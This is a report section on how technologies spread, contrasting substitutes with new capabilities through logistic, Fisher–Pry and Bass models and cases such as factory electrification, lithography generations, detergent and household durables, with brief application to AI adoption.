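# Does AI spread like a substitute or like a new capability, and what follows for its risks

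## What it means for a technology to replace something or to do something new

Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use through a population. Economists, historians and marketing researchers have studied it in cases as different as hybrid corn, canals, television and mobile phones, and have repeatedly found that most technologies spread slowly and that some spread far more slowly than others. One proposed explanation is that the speed depends on what a technology does for its users. Some technologies replace something or someone that already did the job, as the automatic washing machine replaced the manual one. Others let people do what they could not do before, as radio did by bringing live sound from a distant studio into the home. Artificial intelligence does both. One person uses a chatbot to draft an email that they would otherwise have typed, and another uses it to read a letter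 in a language they do not know.

### Measuring how a technology spreads

Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, describes it as a choice between adopting now and putting off the decision. The adopter spends money and time on the purchase, training and setup, mostly at the start, and cannot recover them, while the benefits arrive over years. This gives people who doubt the benefits a reason to wait, and those who have already adopted rarely return to the old way.

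Intensity of use is how much adopters use the technology, for example the share of their working hours they spend with it. A firm where one employee opens a chatbot twice a year and a firm whose staff use one all day both count as adopters, so adoption can be high even when use is very low.

Historical data mix measures of adoption with measures of use. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2006) covers 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries. It counts mobile phones per head, which is close to adoption, but telegrams per head, which is use. For ships and spinning machines, it measures the share of all equipment that has the new design. Hall plots the electrification of American factories as the share of horsepower that came from electric motors, which rose from about 4% in 1898 to a plateau near 90% around 1940. A count of factories with at least one electric motor would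 probably have risen sooner. A claim that one technology spread faster than another is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted.

Whatever the measure, a successful technology's spread usually follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then slowing again as few non-users remain. Hall gives two explanations, and both can hold at once. The first is that people differ in how much they stand to gain, so a falling price brings in a few enthusiasts, then the large middle group, then the reluctant. The second is that people learn about the technology from one another, much as they catch a disease, so it spreads fastest when there are already many users and still many non-users.

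The usual formula for the S-curve is the logistic function:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

F(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted by time t. The midpoint m is the date when that share reaches one half and growth is fastest. Changing m shifts the curve earlier or later without altering its shape. The constant k sets how steep the curve is, so changing k compresses or stretches it. The curve obeys dF/dt = kF(1 − F). As in the disease comparison, growth is proportional to the share who already use the technology, F, times the share who do not yet, 1 − F.

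Takeover time is the number of years a technology needs to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual users or market. Solving the formula for time gives the date at which the share equals p:

t = m + (1/k) × ln(p / (1 − p))

The logarithm is ln 9 at 90% and −ln 9 at 10%, so the gap between the two dates is 2 ln 9 / k = ln 81 / k, or about 4.39 / k.

Grübler, in *Time for a Change* (1996), fitted a logistic curve to the mileage of American canals in operation and found a ceiling of about 4,000 miles, a midpoint in 1835 and a takeover time of 31 years, which makes k about 0.14 per year. The network grew by some 15% a year in its early years, passing 400 miles around 1820 and 3,600 miles around 1850. Grübler puts the takeover time for cars replacing horses on American roads at only 12 years, which makes k about 0.37.

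Nobody knows a technology's ceiling, the final level of adoption, until it has finished spreading. A technology used by 40% of adults is four-fifths of the way up its curve if it will eventually reach 50% of them, but has not yet passed the midpoint if it will eventually reach everyone. Any takeover time for a technology that is still spreading, including AI, therefore depends on a guess about its ceiling.

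The logistic curve also fits the very beginning badly. *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997), a study of really new household durables, found that sales stayed low and then jumped by more than 400% on average. Takeoff is the point when sales or use of a new product first jump after a slow start. A logistic curve has no jump, and Hall notes that the closest it comes is where it bends upward most sharply, when about a fifth of eventual users have adopted.

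### Substitutes and new capabilities

A substitute is a technology that does something another technology, service or person already does for the user. Whatever it competes with is its predecessor. A new capability is a technology that lets a user do something they could not do or afford before.

Comin and Hobijn drew a similar distinction to test whether the makers of old technologies lobby to hold back new ones. They describe two senses in which a technology can lack a competing predecessor. In the vertical sense, it does the old task so much more efficiently that the old way cannot compete. The telegraph, for example, cut the time to send a page of text from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, and the cost by a factor of 100. In the horizontal sense, it performs important tasks that were not feasible before. Electric arc furnaces, for example, made it possible to produce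 stainless steel.

The vertical sense does not fit well with the ordinary idea of a substitute. The telegraph carried messages, as couriers did, so it was a much better substitute for a bank that already paid couriers, but a new capability for a shopkeeper who could never have paid one. A big enough fall in cost can have the same effect as a new function. Comin and Hobijn can reasonably group the telegraph with the arc furnace, since they ask whether the old industry can still resist the new technology. Someone asking whether users already had another way of doing the job would have to split the telegraph's customers into two groups.

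A ready substitute is one that works with existing equipment, infrastructure and habits, so little else has to change. The idea comes from Bento and Wilson (2016), *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, which gives the example of wind power, which fed into existing electricity networks and markets. A technology can do an existing job without being a ready substitute. The motor car did the horse's job, but it needed oil refineries, filling stations and surfaced roads before it could do that job everywhere.

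### Tools, workers, tasks and products

Discussions of AI often confuse this distinction with others, such as the one between replacing a tool and replacing a worker, which differ mainly in who decides and who loses. An electrician who swaps a hand-held wire stripper for an electric one chooses the new tool and keeps the work. If a contractor buys a robot to install the cables, the electrician loses the work without having made the choice. Both machines are substitutes. The extreme case of replacing a worker is a drop-in worker, an AI system that could fill a human job as a new employee would.

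Automating a task also differs from assisting with it. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine two AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One directs an untrained person step by step, so the mechanic's expertise loses its value. The other recommends tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who still decides what to do. The difference matters a great deal for wages, but either tool could be a substitute, because airlines already pay people to keep aircraft flying. Automation can also provide a new capability. Measuring blood glucose once took so much expertise that many diabetics could not easily do it, and an automatic meter made it possible for them.

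Making an old product more cheaply is also different from making a new one. The OECD's *Oslo Manual* (2018), a set of guidelines for surveys of innovation, separates new goods and services from new business processes, the activities by which a firm produces them. It defines novelty relative to the firm's own earlier products and processes, so a method that is routine in one company can be an innovation in another. A firm can also adopt a substitute and end up with a new product, as when a steelmaker replaced an older furnace with an arc furnace and began to sell stainless steel.

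Four examples from Acemoglu and colleagues give a different combination of answers each time.

| Technology | What it replaces | Effect on the worker's task | Product | Substitute or new capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cable stripper | A hand tool | Assists the electrician | Same wiring, faster | Substitute |
| Cable-installing robot | The electrician's labour | Automates it | Same wiring, cheaper | Substitute |
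| Pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen | A blood draw, a laboratory test and a clinician's reading | Lets a medical technician do it | Same measurement, cheaper | Substitute for the hospital, new capability for the technician |
| Ethernet network | Little that the building had before | Adds new installation work | New service | New capability |

The last column is a judgement based on the definitions of substitute and new capability. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies by their effect on the value of workers' expertise and stress that most real technologies combine several types.

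### Why the line is hard to draw

Every technology replaces something if it is described broadly enough. Grübler points out that people always have some existing means of travelling and communicating, so no technology is entirely free of competitors. Television is the standard example of a technology that is hard to classify. It competed with newspapers as a way to deliver news and advertisements, and Comin and Hobijn cite experiments in which people remembered advertisements no better from television or radio than from print. But it also brought moving pictures and sound into the living room, which no newspaper could do. Comin and Hobijn run their analysis with radio and television coded both ways, as replacements for newspapers and as something new.

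A workable test is to ask what the user would have done otherwise. If they would have got much the same result another way, the technology is a substitute for them, and if they would have gone without, it is a new capability. The answer therefore varies from one user to the next. Railways carried freight only two or three times as fast as canals, so canals were a close predecessor where they existed. Countries without navigable rivers had no such predecessor, so Comin and Hobijn classify freight railways differently from country to country.

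A chatbot that answers a medical question can likewise be a substitute for one person and something new for a neighbor, even when the software and the answer are identical. It replaces a phone call for a patient who could have reached a doctor that afternoon. For someone with no doctor, it may be the only advice available, although that person might also have asked a relative or searched the web. Whether those count as the same function again depends on how broadly one describes it.

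A technology's classification can also change over time. Cars first replaced horses and carriages, and had finished doing so by the 1930s. Then, in Grübler's account, they opened new markets, including the daily commute that created suburbs, which in turn created more demand for cars. Measuring the car's spread over the whole century would therefore average its spread as a substitute with its spread as a new capability.

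### The hypothesis and its rival

This report tests the hypothesis that substitutes spread more slowly than new capabilities. The gain from adopting a technology is the improvement over what the user already has, so a close older option makes that gain small. Hall compares the automatic washing machine with radio. Both arrived in American homes in the early 1920s, and radio spread much faster, perhaps partly because households already had fairly good manual washing machines but nothing much like radio. This is only suggestive, since the two products differed in many other ways.

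The rival hypothesis is that ready substitutes spread faster because buyers can fit them into existing arrangements. Bento and Wilson measured the early phase of 16 energy technologies, from first regular commercial production to 2.5% of the potential market. That phase averaged 17 years for ready substitutes and 31 years for technologies that were not. Bento and Wilson treat the result as indicative only, because the comparison is between five technologies and six, and they assigned the categories by their own judgement.

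Both hypotheses could be true. Some substitutes are not ready, such as the car. Comin and Hobijn say it had a close predecessor because it was no faster than the train, while Bento and Wilson count it among the technologies that needed much else to change. The two claims may also concern different parts of the curve. The early phase ends at 2.5%, before takeover time begins at 10%, so a long early phase delays the midpoint m but need not lower k, the speed of spread.

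Whether a technology replaces something or does something new matters for risk partly because it affects how fast the technology spreads. People encounter a technology's harms by using it, so the faster it spreads, the more use accumulates before anyone has learned to prevent those harms. The distinction also affects who can catch mistakes. A substitute often enters work that somebody already supervises, while a new capability may reach people who have no doctor, employer or inspector to notice when something goes wrong.

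## How a technology that replaces another spreads

A substitute enters a market that its predecessor already serves, so researchers can follow its spread with one number, its share of that market. *A simple substitution model of technological change* (Fisher and Pry, 1971) proposes a rule for how that share grows. The rule measures the speed of a substitution well, but it does not explain why one takes ten years and another nearly sixty. That depends on what makes buyers keep the old technology.

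### The Fisher–Pry model

Fisher and Pry treat a technological advance as a competition between a new and an old way of meeting the same need. They assume that once the new way has taken a few percent of the market, it will go on to take the rest. They also assume that its percentage growth rate is proportional to the share that the old way still holds, so the share follows the logistic curve. The ceiling is now the whole market, so nobody has to guess it. If f is the new technology's share, dividing it by the old one's gives a simpler form:

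f / (1 − f) = exp(k(t − m))

The ratio of new to old therefore grows by the same percentage every year. If k is 0.2, it grows by 22% a year, whether the new technology has 2% of the market or 90%. On a logarithmic scale the ratio follows a straight line, which a forecaster can extend to project future years.

Cotton mills in North Carolina are an example of how to fit the model. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) used state reports to identify which mills had electric power. In 1905, 5% of them did, so the ratio of electric to non-electric mills was 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. By 1926 the share was 83% and the ratio was 0.83/0.17, or 4.88. The ratio rose 93-fold in 21 years, so k is ln(93)/21, or about 0.216. That puts the midpoint late in 1918 and the takeover time at 4.39/0.216, or about 20 years.

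A line can be drawn through any two points, so this calculation measures the speed without testing the model. Longer series give better evidence. Peterka's *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (1977) reproduces Fisher and Pry's results for 17 substitutions, most of which lie close to a single curve once each is rescaled to its own takeover time. The main outlier is synthetic rubber, which a large wartime effort pushed ahead of its earlier trend. Takeover times vary widely. Synthetic rubber took 58 years to replace natural rubber, and the open-hearth furnace took 42 years to replace the Bessemer process in steelmaking, but the basic oxygen furnace replaced the open hearth in 10.5 years.

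The weakest part of the model is its assumption that a substitution always runs to completion. Fisher and Pry's list includes plastic replacing metal in cars, with a projected midpoint in 1981, ten years after they published, but cars are still mostly metal. In steelmaking, as many as four processes competed at once, by Grübler's count, and some of them lost ground before they had finished replacing their predecessors. Fisher and Pry's list also leaves out the many substitutions that stalled early, because it includes only those that were already well under way.

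Peterka offers an explanation of the regular pattern, based on how producers finance growth. The simplest version assumes that each technology pays for its own expansion out of its earnings. Suppose a product sells at price p whichever way it is made, costs c_old or c_new per unit to make, and needs an investment of α for each unit of extra yearly capacity. Output from the new process then grows at a rate of (p − c_new)/α a year, and output from the old process at (p − c_old)/α. The ratio of new to old grows at the difference between these rates, and the price cancels out:

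k = (c_old − c_new) / α

If the new process saves $4 a unit and a unit of yearly capacity costs $20, k is 0.2 and the takeover time is 22 years. If it saves only $2, the takeover time is 44 years. The speed depends on the new technology's advantage over its predecessor, not on its absolute quality. The same advantage leads to a slower takeover in industries that need a lot of capital.

### Equipment that still works

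Peterka's formula describes producers who are expanding, but many potential users already own equipment that does the job. If they replace it only when it wears out, its lifetime limits the speed of substitution. Suppose a machine lasts 15 years and the machines in use are evenly spread in age. One-fifteenth of them wear out each year, so at most a third will have been replaced after five years, even if every buyer chooses the new technology. A growing industry can switch faster, because the machines it adds can all be of the new type. If the total number of machines grows by 5% a year, the new technology could make up 48% of them after five years.

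An owner deciding whether to scrap a working machine compares the cost of running it with the cost of buying and running a new one, because the money paid for the old machine is already spent. When the old machine fails, the owner has to buy something anyway, so a small advantage is enough to make them choose the new type.

A new technology may need a large advantage before owners scrap working equipment early to adopt it. An open-hearth furnace took about eight hours to make a batch of steel, and a basic oxygen furnace took less than one, which helps explain why the oxygen furnace took over in little more than a decade. Cars could replace horses quickly without early scrapping. Grübler found that cars and catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, both had takeover times of 12 years, and suggests this is because horses and cars have similar working lives of about ten to twelve years.

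Damron found a related effect in North Carolina, where factories using steam were more likely to electrify than factories using water power. Damron attributes this to sunk investment in the existing technology. Dams and water wheels were expensive to build but cheap to run, so their owners had less to gain by switching.

The age of the old technology may also affect how fast its replacement spreads. In *Multigeneration innovation diffusion*, Pae and Lehmann studied 45 new technologies in 15 industries and found that adoption took from two years for memory chips to more than 30 for steelmaking. Users adopted a new generation of a technology more slowly when more time had passed since the previous one. Pae and Lehmann attribute this to resistance to upgrading, which holds back the first purchases, and find that imitation is stronger once adoption has begun. But the gap may not be the cause,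 because industries with long-lived equipment probably have both long gaps and slow replacement. Other marketing researchers have also argued that the estimates are statistically biased.

### A small gain and a fixed cost

A buyer who replaces an old technology gains only the improvement over it, and that gain has to cover the cost of switching. The cost includes the purchase, training, lost output during the change, and the risk that the new technology will disappoint. If a new machine saves $2,000 a year and switching costs $10,000, the buyer needs five years to break even, before counting interest. If the old machine were better, so that the same new machine saved only $500 a year, breaking even would take 20 years.

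Robinson (1980), in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution, and Technological Change*, compares two cases at opposite extremes. Computers became orders of magnitude more efficient than people at calculation. Fruit-picking machines were not much more efficient than hand pickers, and they spread slowly and only where wages were high. When the advantage is that small, local prices can determine whether switching is profitable.

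New technologies also tend to cost the most at first. Robinson's model includes a learning curve, so costs fall as total output accumulates. If a new product starts at ten times the cost of the old one, its makers lose money on every sale at the going price, so they cannot invest and their costs never fall. They can avoid this by finding a niche where buyers will pay more. Plastics first replaced whalebone and tortoiseshell, which were expensive, and only later replaced glass, metal and wood in bulk. A substitution can therefore spend a long time below the few percent of the market at which the Fisher–Pry model starts to apply.

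Even a worthwhile switch may be hard to finance. North Carolina factories owned by corporations were more likely to electrify than those owned by partnerships or individuals. Damron takes this as a sign that smaller owners could not raise the money, but corporations may have differed from other owners in ways the records do not show.

### Improvements to the old technology

The old technology may also improve while the new one spreads. *In with the New?*, a Tuck School of Business article on research by the strategy professors Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor, gives Adner's example of the petrol car. Each gain in the efficiency of petrol engines reduces the advantage of electric cars. A buyer who expects such gains has another reason to wait.

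Learning curves limit how far this can go. A producer who has made a thousand units can double its total output much sooner than one who has made ten million, so costs usually fall faster for the new technology. Some faults also prove impossible to fix. Sparks from wood-burning locomotives set fire to American forests and towns, and nineteenth-century inventors registered more than a thousand patents for devices to stop them. According to Grübler, none solved the problem, which ended only when diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam.

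### Rebuilding the factory around the motor

Electric motors did the same job in factories as steam engines, but most of the gain came only after owners rearranged the factories around them. The economic historian Paul David used this argument in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. According to History News Network's summary of the paper, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

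A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners therefore stacked the work on several floors around the engine, and every belt ran at the same speed. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes how factories moved away from this arrangement in three stages:

1. Owners replaced the steam engine or water wheel with a large electric motor and kept the long shafts.
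2. They divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor of its own.
3. They gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

A factory that stopped at the first stage had little to gain. Damron cites an estimate that energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so halving the energy bill would have cut total costs by at most 1.5%. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, likewise concludes that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same labour and capital.

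The increase came mainly from the layout. Once each machine had its own motor, managers could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, so workers didn't have to carry materials back and forth between stages. Moving materials accounted for more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill, according to another estimate that Damron cites. Managers could also shut down one part of the plant for repairs while the rest kept running.

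Rearranging a factory often meant putting up a new building, and the old buildings still worked. David argued that owners therefore put off the full change until their existing plants had lost their value, which delayed most of the gain until the 1920s. In 13 of the 14 major groups of American manufacturing industries, productivity grew faster in that decade than in the previous one. Economists attribute between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity from 1919 to 1929 to electrification.

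Those figures describe whole industries, but Damron compares individual factories in North Carolina. The ones that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that did not. They did not move to better products or run more night shifts, and their extra capital and energy explain relatively little of the rise in output per worker. Better organisation of the work could plausibly explain the rest, though Damron's records don't cover floor plans.

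The same data show that limited access to power, as well as the need to reorganise, delayed electrification. Factories near a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres, because the grid did not yet carry power much farther. Beyond that distance, a mill owner who was willing to rebuild might have had no current to buy.

The records also show only whether a mill used electricity, so a mill with one motor turning its old shafts counts the same as one rebuilt around individual motors. The takeover time of 20 years therefore measures how quickly mills adopted electricity. Use rose more slowly. Electricity's share of all the power used in American manufacturing went from about 10% in 1900 to 80% in 1930, which gives a takeover time of about 37 years in the Fisher–Pry model. Part of the difference may be because the two figures cover different industries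 and places.

### Opposition

People who make their living from the old technology often try to stop the new one. The Luddites destroyed textile machinery in England between 1811 and 1816, and in 1830 farm workers in the Captain Swing movement attacked threshing machines. Grübler fitted a logistic curve to the Swing attacks and found that they spread like a new technology, with a ceiling of about 250 machines. Their takeover time was 13 days, so opposition could spread much faster than the machines themselves.

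The delay such attacks caused is harder to judge, and Grübler does not estimate it. Opposition can also eventually help a technology by exposing faults that its makers then correct. Owners can resist more quietly than machine-breakers, for example by lobbying for laws against a competitor. Comin and Hobijn set out to test this kind of resistance.

### Ten generations of chipmaking equipment

Several of these delays usually act at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Adner and Kapoor tried to separate two of them by studying lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns on silicon with light. The industry went through ten generations of equipment between 1972 and 2009, and each performed better than the one before. Some generations dominated the market within two years, while others took as long as 11 years or never gained wide acceptance, according to the Tuck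 School of Business. Ignorance and indifference cannot explain much of this difference in speed, because the customers were chipmakers who knew about the new machines and wanted them.

Adner and Kapoor collected data on every tool in each generation and interviewed more than 30 industry experts. Besides performance, they measured how far the new equipment depended on other parts of the manufacturing process that engineers still had to develop, such as new lenses, masks or light-sensitive coatings. They call this the emergence challenge. They also measured the extension opportunity, meaning how much further engineers could improve the old equipment. Combining high and low values of each gives four regimes.

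| New technology's need for new complements | Room to improve the old technology | Adner and Kapoor's name | Pace of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Creative destruction | Fastest |
| Low | High | Robust coexistence | Intermediate |
| High | Low | Illusion of resilience | Intermediate |
| High | High | Robust resilience | Slowest |

In the two intermediate regimes, the new technology spreads at a similar pace but for different reasons. In robust coexistence, the new technology starts selling at once, but the old one keeps improving and holds on to many of its customers. In the illusion of resilience, the old technology keeps its market only because the new one is not yet usable, and it loses ground quickly once the missing parts arrive. Before then, a forecaster who looked only at sales could easily think the old technology was secure.

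The attempt to make chips with 157-nanometre light shows how both obstacles can combine. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, so in the early 2000s toolmakers developed 157-nanometre machines to replace those using 193-nanometre light. The new machines needed new lens materials, masks and coatings that proved difficult to make. Meanwhile, engineers found that a thin layer of water between the lens and the silicon let 193-nanometre light print finer patterns than before. Chipmakers adopted the water layer and abandoned the 157-nanometre machines.

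Adner and Kapoor found that the two variables together had a large and statistically significant effect on the rate of adoption. Ten generations in one industry are a small sample, and the rapid pace in the creative destruction regime comes from their statistical model. Experts who know how a substitution turned out may remember its obstacles as larger or smaller than they seemed at the time. Still, every generation performed better than the last, so the study gives good reason to doubt that better performance is enough for rapid adoption.

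### What slows a ready substitute

A ready substitute avoids most of these delays. Users need no new complements, no new layout and little training, so switching is easy and a small improvement can justify it. They can also try the substitute without committing to it.

Synthetic detergent is a good example because it was used in the same washtub as soap, and households ran out of soap every few weeks. Over a five-year period after the Second World War, American soap production fell from 3.7 billion pounds a year to 2.3 billion, while detergent production rose from 400 million to 1.8 billion, according to figures from the soap makers' trade association reported in Time magazine. Total production was 4.1 billion pounds at both dates, which is consistent with detergent replacing soap almost pound for pound. Detergent's share rose from 9.8% to 43.9%, which gives a k of about 0.40 and a takeover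 time of 11 years, roughly half that of electricity in the cotton mills.

Some substitutes are ready to use but can't spread until old equipment wears out. Drivers had to change very little to use a catalytic converter, but it came with a new car, so it could spread only as fast as people replaced their cars. Zero-emission cars face a much longer delay because they also need a new energy supply. Grübler estimated in the 1990s that the United States would scrap 99% of its cars within two to three decades, but that building the energy supply for their replacements would take longer.

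The spread of a substitute also depends on how much it improves on the original and on the opposition it meets. People could use margarine in place of butter without changing their habits, but its makers had only limited success. *Conditions and Trends of Consumption*, a study of the market for fats, attributes this partly to margarine's taste, colour and how easily it spread on bread, and partly to hostile legislation. It says that people will accept a substitute for a food they are attached to only if it is a nearly perfect imitation. Makers of vegetable shortening avoided comparison with lard by selling it under their own brand names instead of as a substitute.

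A drop-in worker would be a ready substitute for an employee, because the employer could keep its existing software, procedures and managers. Employers would not have to wait for a machine to wear out, but many might prefer to keep their staff and use AI only to fill posts as people left. The speed of replacement would then depend on staff turnover, as it depends on the life of equipment for machines. If a fifth of the remaining human staff left each year, AI could fill about two-thirds of the posts in five years. A new machine could replace only about a third of the old ones in that time if the old ones lasted 15 years. Employers who were willing to dismiss people could move faster, though they would be more likely to meet opposition from staff. Customers might also object to an imperfect imitation, as butter eaters did to margarine.

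## How a technology that does something new spreads

A new capability has no predecessor to take market share from, so researchers measure its spread by counting first-time buyers. They most often describe that spread with a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested on sales of eleven household products. The model shows how a product spreads once people have begun to copy one another, but it leaves out the wait before that, when most of the difficulties with a new capability occur.

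### The Bass model

Let F be the share of eventual users who have already adopted. Bass assumed that the chance of a remaining person adopting in a given year is p + qF, so it rises as others adopt. Multiplying that chance by the share who have not adopted yet gives the rate of growth:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The coefficient p measures adoption that does not depend on other users, such as adoption prompted by an advertisement, and q measures imitation. Bass's followers long took imitation to mean word of mouth, but Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, add two other influences. Some products become more useful as more people own them, and people also copy buyers whose status or group they would like to share.

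If p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic curve that Fisher and Pry used for substitutions. But then a product with no users never gains any, so someone has to adopt a new capability without an example to follow.

Hauser, Tellis and Griffin (2006), in *Research on Innovation*, report that p averages about 0.03 and q about 0.4, though q varies a lot between products. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, a product gains 3% of its eventual users a year at launch and 8.5% a year once a fifth have adopted. Growth is fastest when F reaches (q − p)/2q, or 46%, at about 11% a year. That happens at

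t = ln(q/p) / (p + q) = ln(12.67) / 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

The full solution of the equation gives the date for any other share:

F(t) = (1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) exp(−(p + q)t))

In this example, the product reaches 10% of its eventual users after 2.3 years and 90% after 11.8, so its takeover time is 9.5 years. About a fifth of users adopt independently, and the rest adopt by imitation.

A shortage of first users mostly delays the start of a product's spread. If very few people try the product unprompted, so that p is 0.003 instead of 0.03, growth peaks after 12.6 years, about twice as late, but the takeover time rises only from 9.5 years to 11.3.

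Even 6.2 years probably understates the wait after launch. Muller and Peres explain in *Innovation Diffusion* that the model assumes everyone is connected to everyone else and imitation begins immediately. In reality, people take time to start talking about a new product, so two products can have similar values of p and q even if one took off much later. Researchers also often fit the model only to sales after takeoff, which leaves out the slow years.

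The model also forecasts poorly while a product is still new. According to Hauser and colleagues, estimates from six years of sales can differ greatly from those from eight, and a forecaster needs to know when sales took off and when they slowed down. By then, most of the growth has happened. A good fit also doesn't prove that people imitate one another, because falling prices can produce the same curve.

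### Competing with nothing

Most of the delays that slow a substitute don't apply to a new capability. Its users have no working machine to scrap and no established routine for the job. No trade depends on an older way of doing it, so no one has an obvious reason to break the machines or lobby against them. Muller and Peres cite a study by Dekimpe, Parker and Sarvary, who found that a large stock of older equipment slowed the spread of digital telephone switches. This evidence is indirect because the switches were replacements, but it suggests that a technology with no older equipment to replace should spread faster.

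A new capability has no existing standard to match. A translation that gets one sentence in ten wrong is of little use to a publisher who employs a translator, but it may greatly help a tourist who would otherwise understand nothing.

In *What is disruptive innovation* (2015), Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, describes two ways a newcomer can enter a market that established firms neglect. It can offer a cheap, adequate product to customers who are paying for more quality than they need, or it can sell to people who previously bought nothing. He called the second way competing against non-consumption.

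Sony's first transistor radios are an example of the second approach. Living Economics, an educational website that draws on Christensen's work, describes them as much worse than the valve radios in people's living rooms. But they ran on batteries, so teenagers could listen out of their parents' hearing, in places like parks where they would otherwise have had no music.

Some non-consumers, however, already have an alternative. Christensen's example of a neglected market is photocopying. Xerox sold to large corporations, while small organisations made do with carbon paper or stencil duplicators until cheap personal copiers arrived. If the test is what the user would have done otherwise, the personal copier was partly a substitute for these older methods, and it was easy to sell because they were poor.

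The lack of opposition may not last. Sony improved its radios and eventually overtook the established radio makers. A product that begins as a new capability can become a substitute as it gets better, and will then face opposition from the owners, workers and suppliers who depend on what it replaces.

A crude product may not sell widely even if buyers have no alternative. In *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, Agarwal and Bayus argue that sales in new markets start low because the first versions are primitive. They studied consumer and industrial products launched in the United States over a 150-year period, and found that the arrival of new firms explained when sales took off better than falling prices did. They think the new firms improved the product, or at least buyers' opinion of it. Firms may also enter because they expect sales to rise, in which case their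 arrival would partly reflect the expected takeoff rather than cause it.

### Learning what it is for

A household considering its first washing machine in the 1920s knew how long the laundry took and what a cleaner shirt looked like. Someone buying a technology that does something new has no such experience, and may not know what they would use it for, how often, or whether they would tire of it. Waiting for others to try it first is often sensible, but nobody learns the answers if everyone waits.

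A new product may depend on other things that don't exist yet. Hauser and colleagues give the examples of DVD players, which needed films on DVD, and alternative-fuel vehicles, which need refuelling stations. Film studios had little reason to release DVDs until people owned players, and people had little reason to buy players until there were films. Rival standards give buyers another reason to wait, because they may choose the one that loses.

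The usefulness of some products also depends directly on how many other people use them. The first owner of a fax machine had nobody to fax. Peres and colleagues describe how most people wait to adopt such products until enough others have, so adoption is slow at first and then surges. Researchers disagree about whether the surge makes up for the slow start. Mobile phones largely avoided the problem of having nobody to contact, because their first owners could call any ordinary telephone.

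Makers of a new capability may not know its best uses any better than its buyers do, so they can advertise the product but not the uses that nobody has found yet. Users try it in different settings, drop most of what they try, and pass on what works. Their discoveries often lead to changes in the product.

### How long takeoff takes

In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis measured how long new household products took to reach their first jump in sales. They studied 31 successful types of product introduced in the United States, from cars in 1898 to satellite television in 1990. Products introduced before the Second World War took 18 years on average to reach that jump, and those introduced afterwards took six.

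When the 16 post-war products took off, their prices had fallen to 63% of the launch price on average, and only 1.7% of the potential market had bought one. In the Bass example with typical values, a product reaches 1.7% in about six months. The real products took six years, so the typical values leave out most of the early wait.

Golder and Tellis found that price and the number of existing owners were closely related to the timing of takeoff. Many products took off when their price first fell close to $1,000, $500 or $100. But growing sales and production also lower prices, so, as Golder and Tellis acknowledge, price cuts may not explain the whole relationship. At launch, their statistical model could predict a product's takeoff date with an average error of 1.9 years, which is fairly small but applies only to products that eventually succeeded.

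It isn't clear why the wait became so much shorter. Muller and Peres report that diffusion is faster in richer countries, and that p is higher in countries where more people have television. Rising incomes and broadcast advertising could therefore explain part of the change. Peres and colleagues also describe a study of 12 product types in which more recent products took off sooner because of their later date, not because they were newer versions of an earlier technology.

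These averages do not show how long a new capability takes to catch on compared with a substitute. The sample mixes products that did something new with substitutes, and Golder and Tellis leave the effect of competing substitutes and missing complements to later research. The sample also leaves out failures, so a product that would have needed 30 years to catch on, but whose maker gave up after ten, does not appear in the averages.

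Growth can also stall after takeoff. Hauser and colleagues estimate that rapid growth lasts about eight years and is often followed by a slump of about five. Peres and colleagues suggest that one cause is that enthusiasts and ordinary buyers adopt at different speeds and rarely talk to each other. If ordinary buyers want different things, the enthusiasts' discoveries may not help them much, and someone has to find the mainstream uses separately.

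### How inventors reuse unfamiliar ideas

Patents provide some evidence on whether more novel technologies take longer to catch on. Veugelers, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019), in *How Fast Is This Novel Technology Going to Be a Hit?*, looked for European patents that combined two technical classes for the first time and counted the later patents that used the same combination. They fitted a logistic curve to the counts for each of 10,782 combinations. The average ceiling was 67 patents, and combinations took an average of 5.9 years to reach 10% of their ceiling.

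One combination began with the "onco-mouse", a mouse that Harvard researchers had genetically altered to make it prone to cancer. Its 1985 patent brought together two fields, isolating genes and injecting material into animals. Other inventors then used the same approach to make animals with diabetes, Alzheimer's disease or cystic fibrosis. The combination's ceiling was 267 patents, four times the average, and it took about eight years to reach 10% of that ceiling.

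The rest of the sample shows a similar pattern. When the two combined classes came from the same broad technical field, inventors took up the combination 14.4 months sooner, but its ceiling was about nine patents lower. Combinations of familiar parts also started sooner, but the effect was small. When the parts had 50% more earlier patents, the combination started only 1.2 months sooner. Veugelers and colleagues attribute both results to the effort of learning, since an inventor who wants to combine distant fields may have to acquire new skills or find colleagues who have them.

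Their estimates also imply that distant combinations catch up. A combination from a single field takes about 17 months longer than a distant one to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, so it loses its early lead and reaches 90% about three months after the distant one. As in the Bass example with a smaller p, unfamiliarity delays the start but does not seem to slow the growth that follows.

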